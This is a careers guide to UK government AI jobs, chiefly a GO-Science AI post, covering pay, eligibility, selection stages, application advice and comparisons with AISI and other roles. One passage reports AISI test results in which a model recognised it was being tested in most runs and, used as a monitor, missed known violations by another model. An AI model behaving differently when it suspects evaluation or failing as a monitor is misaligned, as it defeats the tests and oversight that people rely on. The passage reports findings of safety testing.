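GO-Science wanted candidates with a strong understanding of how AI models work and of the current state of the field, but it did not require expert-level working knowledge. It asked for a degree in science, engineering or technology and did not ask for a doctorate. The other essential criteria were managing projects, building relationships, influencing people and explaining technical subjects. GO-Science said the job would suit an AI researcher who wanted experience of government, or a civil servant who already understood AI.

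The copy of the advert reposted on a public-sector jobs board gives no grade. The post is almost certainly SEO, because its salary range of £44,620 to £52,090 starts above the business department's HEO range, ends below the justice ministry's Grade 7 range and largely overlaps the ministry's SEO range. Applicants for a similar job should confirm the grade on the official listing, since it determines the standard that interviewers expect.

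GO-Science expected new entrants to start at the minimum of the range, £7,470 below the maximum. The employer also contributes 28.97% of salary, or £12,926 a year, to a defined benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income in retirement. This adds a good deal to the value of the package but doesn't increase take-home pay.

### From application to reserve list

Selection follows Success Profiles, the civil service's standard framework for assessing candidates. For the AI post it went as follows.

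1. **Application.** Candidates sent a CV and a personal statement of up to 500 words, explaining why they wanted the job and how their experience met the criteria. There were six essential criteria, which leaves about 70 words for each after a short paragraph on motivation.
2. **Sift.** A panel scored both documents. If too many people applied, it would score only the CV. In the later DSIT campaign the equivalent shortcut was to score only the statement, so each document has to make the case by itself.
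3. **Interview.** GO-Science tested three behaviours: Communicating and Influencing, Making Effective Decisions, and Delivering at Pace. Behaviour questions ask what the candidate has done in the past. Strengths questions ask what the candidate does well and enjoys, and are harder to rehearse.
4. **Presentation and written exercise.** Candidates did both at the interview stage and received the details shortly beforehand.
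5. **Vetting.** The successful candidate needed baseline identity and employment checks, a criminal record check and a counter-terrorist check. The justice ministry's two Innovation Strategist posts needed the more demanding Security Check.
6. **Reserve list.** GO-Science keeps the names of good candidates who just miss out for 12 months and may offer them a similar job, sometimes at a lower grade.

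Somebody who did well in the May campaign could still receive an offer from the reserve list in spring 2027, and GO-Science could fill a vacancy that way without advertising it. Applying for a job that seems slightly out of reach can therefore lead to an offer later.

The post was open to UK and Irish nationals, Commonwealth nationals who already had the right to work in the UK, and nationals of the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein with settled or pre-settled status. Some family members and some Turkish nationals also qualified. An American or Chinese researcher on a UK work visa would generally not qualify. The campaign offered no visa sponsorship, so an Indian or Canadian researcher abroad who needed a visa could not take the job, despite being a Commonwealth national.

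Fellowships have more flexible nationality rules. The DSIT Fellowship required applicants to have a UK employer and the right to work in the UK, but not citizenship. UKRI accepts international researchers employed by an eligible UK organisation, although individual hosts can add nationality or clearance rules.

### Turning a research project into evidence

Researchers often have good evidence for "Communicating and Influencing" and describe the wrong half of it. Take an invented case, in which a machine-learning researcher has built a tool that drafts discharge summaries for a hospital. A first attempt at an answer might be:

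> I built a transformer-based summarisation pipeline, identified contamination between the training and test data, and presented my findings to stakeholders, who found them useful.

This could all be true, but the panel would learn almost nothing about whether the researcher can change anyone's mind. Here is the same project again:

> Three weeks before the hospital planned to launch our tool, I found a flaw in our testing. The real error rate was 11%, not 4%. The managers wanted to go ahead and had no patience for statistics, so I dropped my slides and gave them ten of the tool's summaries to check against the patients' notes. They found a wrong drug dose in the second one. The doctors worried that I would kill a tool that saved them an hour a day. I met them separately, and they agreed to sign off every summary for the first two months. I put that option to the managers in a one-page note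 with its cost, and they accepted it the next day. Doctors corrected 43 summaries in the first month.

The machine learning now takes two sentences. The rest shows the researcher choosing different methods for two audiences who disagreed, which is close to the Government Office for Science criterion about adapting to people with varied backgrounds. It also ends with a decision and a number. The interviewers will probably ask what would have happened if the managers had refused, so the candidate also needs an honest answer to that.

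The story has to be cut to about 70 words for the written statement. The flaw, the ten summaries and the managers' decision are worth keeping.

### How good candidates fail

An academic CV that mainly lists publications shows technical knowledge, but that is only one of the six criteria for the AI post. If the panel scores only the CV, it will have little evidence on the other five. A researcher who has supervised two students, run a budget or persuaded a company to share data should say so near the top.

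GO-Science wanted people who could explain new technical topics to non-specialists "in a credible and persuasive way", and the interview tests this. Candidates with deep expertise can fail by being too technical, for example by giving an excellent account of reward hacking that half the panel can't follow.

Other candidates describe their team's work instead of their own. Researchers naturally say "we" because research is collaborative, but interviewers can only give marks for what the candidate did. In the later advert, DSIT said that panels look for examples of the candidate's own work, experience and ability. It also planned to send shortlisted candidates the behaviour questions in advance, which gives them time to prepare specific examples.

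The adverts allow candidates to use AI to help write their applications, provided that every example is truthful and comes from the candidate's own experience. If a candidate leaves in a detail that the AI made up, the department may withdraw the application.

Applicants can also be rejected for missing small instructions. The Ministry of Justice asked for a statement of no more than 750 words, with a separate paragraph on each of two named criteria, and no names on the CV or statement because it shortlists anonymously. It also warned that if many people applied, it might first sift on one criterion, innovation strategy, so a candidate who saved their best material for the other paragraph could have been rejected before anyone read it.

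The usual mistake in UKRI fellowship applications is to write a proposal that could go to any department. Applicants have to show that they understand what their host needs and leave room to design the project together. Professor Ana Manzano, a former fellow, told applicants that she had tailored her application to the department's call and its current priorities. A researcher who wants the next AI position at GO-Science could start by reading the 2026 scenarios and working out which of GO-Science's questions their research could answer.

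## How to judge whether a post is worth taking and where it can lead

GO-Science will hire AI researchers who have never worked in government, but some jobs closer to ministers require that experience. Whether a post is worth a couple of years depends on how much of the work concerns AI risk and whether anybody acts on the results.

### What a good post offers

The holder of the AI post advertised in May 2026 would brief the GCSA, so a fairly junior official's note could reach the Prime Minister in very few steps. The official would also see how senior people use evidence. A minister with ten minutes usually wants to know what could go wrong by next spring, so a briefing can leave out how a benchmark works unless somebody asks.

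Staff at GO-Science also see more of government than a team in one department. If the justice ministry finds that an AI agent leaks case files, and the health department is about to buy the same agent, somebody at GO-Science may be the first to notice that both are dealing with the same product. At the workshops for the 2026 scenarios, even a junior member of the project team could have met many of the people who would later have to plan for AI.

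The *UK Government* page from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, argues that civil servants can improve how the government uses its resources on problems such as the regulation of new technologies. It makes the same argument for international development, animal welfare and climate change, so it is a reason to consider the civil service, but not GO-Science in particular.

### Why the job might disappoint

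GO-Science gives advice but doesn't make the decisions, so somebody there could spend six months on a careful analysis and then watch a minister do something else for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An official in a policy team can at least stay with the issue and try again, while someone at GO-Science may have to move on to a different subject, such as flooding.

The AI jobs also serve two purposes, because the May post was partly about speeding up AI adoption. Since July 2026, the people who direct AI strategy and those who test models have worked elsewhere in government.

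These drawbacks matter less if other departments use what GO-Science produces. Use of the AI scenarios is the easiest to check, because they are public and GO-Science wrote them for other departments.

### Who has used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote in its 2026 report that its first scenarios "have been used widely across government and are in regular demand". The office wants the new set to become a shared baseline for thinking about AI across government, and its Foresight team offers to help departments apply them.

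Independent evidence is much thinner. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, which is real use. But no named policy is known to have changed because of the scenarios, and no parliamentary inquiry is known to have relied on them. The departments at the workshops helped to make the scenarios, but this doesn't show that they used them afterwards.

Departments rarely publish their stress tests, especially when a policy they favour fails, so some use of the sets has probably gone unreported. The 2026 set was also less than six months old in December. But if the first set had shaped a major decision, someone would probably have mentioned it by now.

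The 2026 report recommends six actions to departments, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. One is to work out how a team would know which scenario it was moving towards and what it would need to measure. A department that took this seriously would have a list of indicators and someone responsible for checking them. A candidate could ask GO-Science for an example of a department that has done this.

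### What the Council advised on AI sovereignty

GO-Science staff can also influence AI policy by supporting the Council for Science and Technology. The Council wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in July 2026, and the letter became public on 19 October. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), the letter defined AI sovereignty as enough influence over AI's development and use to meet the UK's goals, gain economic and public value and stay resilient under pressure.

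Without urgent action, the Council warned, the UK could become "a high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported four recommendations:

- Map the country's AI infrastructure.
- Put a single official in charge of coordinating investment decisions.
- Strengthen domestic skills, research and access to data.
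- Test British AI models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign systems.

The Council also suggested giving these trials time on national supercomputers and asked ministers to consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute.

This advice has some bearing on AI risk, because a government that depends entirely on American companies has little leverage if one of them stops sharing its models or ignores a safety request. But the advice is mostly about industrial strength, and using a British model in a hospital would not make a misaligned American model safer.

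It's also hard to tell whether the letter changed anything. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion government plan on the same subject, but there is no known evidence that the Council influenced it. The government does sometimes take the Council's advice. According to the Council's minutes, members welcomed the government's implementation of some of their advice on preventing illness, particularly obesity. The Council for Science and Technology page also lists recent advice on photonics, climate adaptation and the design of AI chips, so anyone who joined the Council's support staff for its AI work would need to be interested in many other subjects too.

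### Whose advice the Prime Minister used in November

The AI Security Institute (AISI) got a much quicker public response. Burnham received its four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) on Sunday 29 November, read from it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and published it that afternoon.

The letter drew on AISI's tests and on data from inside the AI companies, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise the test. When AISI used the model to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. OpenAI's data showed that each working day, each of its researchers was directing almost six eight-hour days of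 work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year.

GO-Science works mainly from desk research and other people's expertise, so it could not have produced the test results. For a researcher who wants to get new measurements to a prime minister, AISI is the better place to look first.

Burnham did not rely on AISI alone. The Prime Minister's Office said he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote that its report a fortnight earlier had set out many of the principles Burnham announced. On Monday evening No 10 published Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), so the Liaison Committee had a written statement from him on the day of the hearing.

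No 10's announcement doesn't mention GO-Science or the GCSA. It gives AISI the next job, publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency in 2027, so AISI's staff will probably be busy with it for much of that year.

Ministers and MPs had been turning to AISI for some time. In a December 2025 written answer on AI systems that might escape human control, Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) told Parliament that AISI's role was to build the evidence base. He gave a similar reply about AI risks in general the following month (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director asking for an urgent meeting, after waiting almost two months for AISI to confirm one.

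This evidence somewhat overstates the gap, because Parliament sends questions to the minister and body responsible, and the GCSA may have advised in private. But a candidate can judge only by public evidence, and almost all the public evidence on the risks of the newest models points to AISI.

AISI is limited by its dependence on companies' cooperation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. AISI also doesn't decide policy. When the business committee asked about regulation in September, the reply came from Narayan (2026) at the Cabinet Office, who said the government was considering the full range of possible interventions.

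### How other AI jobs compare

| Post | Main work | Advertised pay | Technical depth | Closeness to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science AI lead | Explains AI to the GCSA and runs projects | £44,620 to £52,090 | Medium: must understand models, but does no research on them | Supports the Prime Minister's scientific adviser |
| AISI technical post | Tests and studies frontier models | Base salary plus a technical allowance, set out in each advert | High | Results can reach the Prime Minister through AISI's directors |
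| AISI strategy lead | Advises ministers on AI security | £54,415 to £64,995 | Medium: must grasp technical material quickly | Writes directly for ministers |
| AI Taskforce post | Directs and carries out AI strategy | No public figures | Not known | Very close: its chair reports to the Prime Minister |
| Departmental AI policy adviser | Drafts briefings, runs consultations, manages contracts | £36,735 to £43,020 | Low | Works on policy that a minister owns, but at a junior level |

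The pay differences mostly reflect seniority. Judging by the salaries, the departmental adviser is probably an HEO, one grade below the GO-Science post, and the strategy lead is probably a Grade 7, one grade above it. The last two adverts date from before the government broke up DSIT, so candidates should check which department will employ them and which department's pay scale will apply.

**AISI technical posts** suit people who want to run experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* promises pre-release access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and chances to publish. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas, so an American researcher who can't apply to GO-Science may still be eligible. However, AISI listed no open technical roles in late November. The Budget's extra £500 million for AI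 testing and cyber defence may create some, though the money must also go towards protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

**Strategy posts at the AI Security Institute (AISI)** suit people who already know how to get a decision out of government. In its *Strategy Lead* advert, AISI sought "a seasoned Whitehall operator" to join a team of nine. The team's recent problems included reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the law against hacking. Shortlisted candidates had to write a ministerial briefing of up to two pages on an AI issue. AISI encouraged them to use AI and asked which model and prompts they had used. The exercise is good practice for anyone considering policy work, and researchers who hate doing it learn that such work may not suit them.

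**AI Taskforce posts** would suit somebody who wants to carry out policy and is willing to work to a political timetable. There are no known adverts for junior posts. The appointments announced so far are senior, and the Taskforce probably fills many of its other posts with existing civil servants.

**Departmental policy posts** suit graduates and generalists who want responsibility for a small piece of policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Policy Advisor* advert listed exposure to AI as desirable, not essential. The team worked on deepfakes, copyright, the labelling of AI-generated content and AI assurance (checking that a system can be trusted). Assurance has some connection to frontier risk, but most of the other topics have very little.

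GO-Science suits a researcher who has no government experience, enjoys explaining things more than running experiments, and doesn't mind changing subject, even if that means a month away from AI.

### Where people go next

No published statistics show where GO-Science staff go when they leave, and no first-hand account by a junior member of its AI staff has been found. The most likely next steps have to be inferred from job adverts and a few documented careers.

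AISI's strategy post is a plausible target after two years. A GO-Science project lead would have explained technical material, advised a senior official and worked across departments, all of which the advert required. Experience of advising ministers directly would be the weak point, so it makes sense to volunteer for ministerial briefings early. The starting salary was £9,795 higher than at GO-Science. A civil servant could take the job on loan, but only if their department agreed before they applied.

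Documented careers include some moves between the organisations that work on AI. The best-known example is Patrick Vallance, the former GCSA, who returned to chair the Taskforce (Saran, 2026, *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*). Jade Leung, formerly AISI's chief technology officer, now combines her advisory roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office. Asiya Khan's fellowship is a closer model for most researchers, though she too was already an established expert when she arrived.

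These people were already senior or well known, so their careers are weak evidence of the chances of an SEO with two years' experience. The more ordinary options are promotion within GO-Science, a post in a CSA's office or a departmental policy team, or a return to research with a better idea of which questions officials need answered.

Moving to an AI company is possible but can cause trouble. Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan. A junior official would attract far less attention, but anyone who hopes to work for a lab later should ask before joining government what restrictions will apply when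 they leave.

### Questions for the hiring manager

The advert usually names a contact, and a short call before applying can save a wasted application. These questions are worth asking:

1. **What were the team's last three pieces of AI work, and who asked for them?** Work that a department requested is more likely to have a reader.
2. **What did somebody do differently as a result?** One specific example is worth more than a general assurance that the work is popular.
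3. **How did the last person in this job divide their time?** Ask for separate estimates for AI risk, AI adoption and everything else.
4. **How often does the team work with AISI and the AI Taskforce?** A regular meeting set up since July would be a good sign.
5. **How often would I meet the GCSA?** Some posts involve briefing her in person and others pass everything through two managers.
6. **Would this work continue under a new GCSA?** McLean's successor may have other priorities.
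7. **Where did the last two people in the team go, and could I speak to one of them?**

Suppose one manager says the energy department asked for a study of AI agents in the electricity grid, AISI checked the technical section, and the department then changed its emergency plan. Another says their team "engages widely on AI" and recently ran a workshop on chatbots. The first job is much more likely to involve AI risk, even if the second has a better title.

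Words such as "transformation", "productivity" and "growth" in the advert usually mean the job is about getting people to use AI or helping companies sell it. Another bad sign is a list of essential criteria about digital services and organisational change, with nothing on how models work or fail. If neither the advert nor the manager mentions security, misuse, loss of control or AISI, the post probably has little to do with AI risk.
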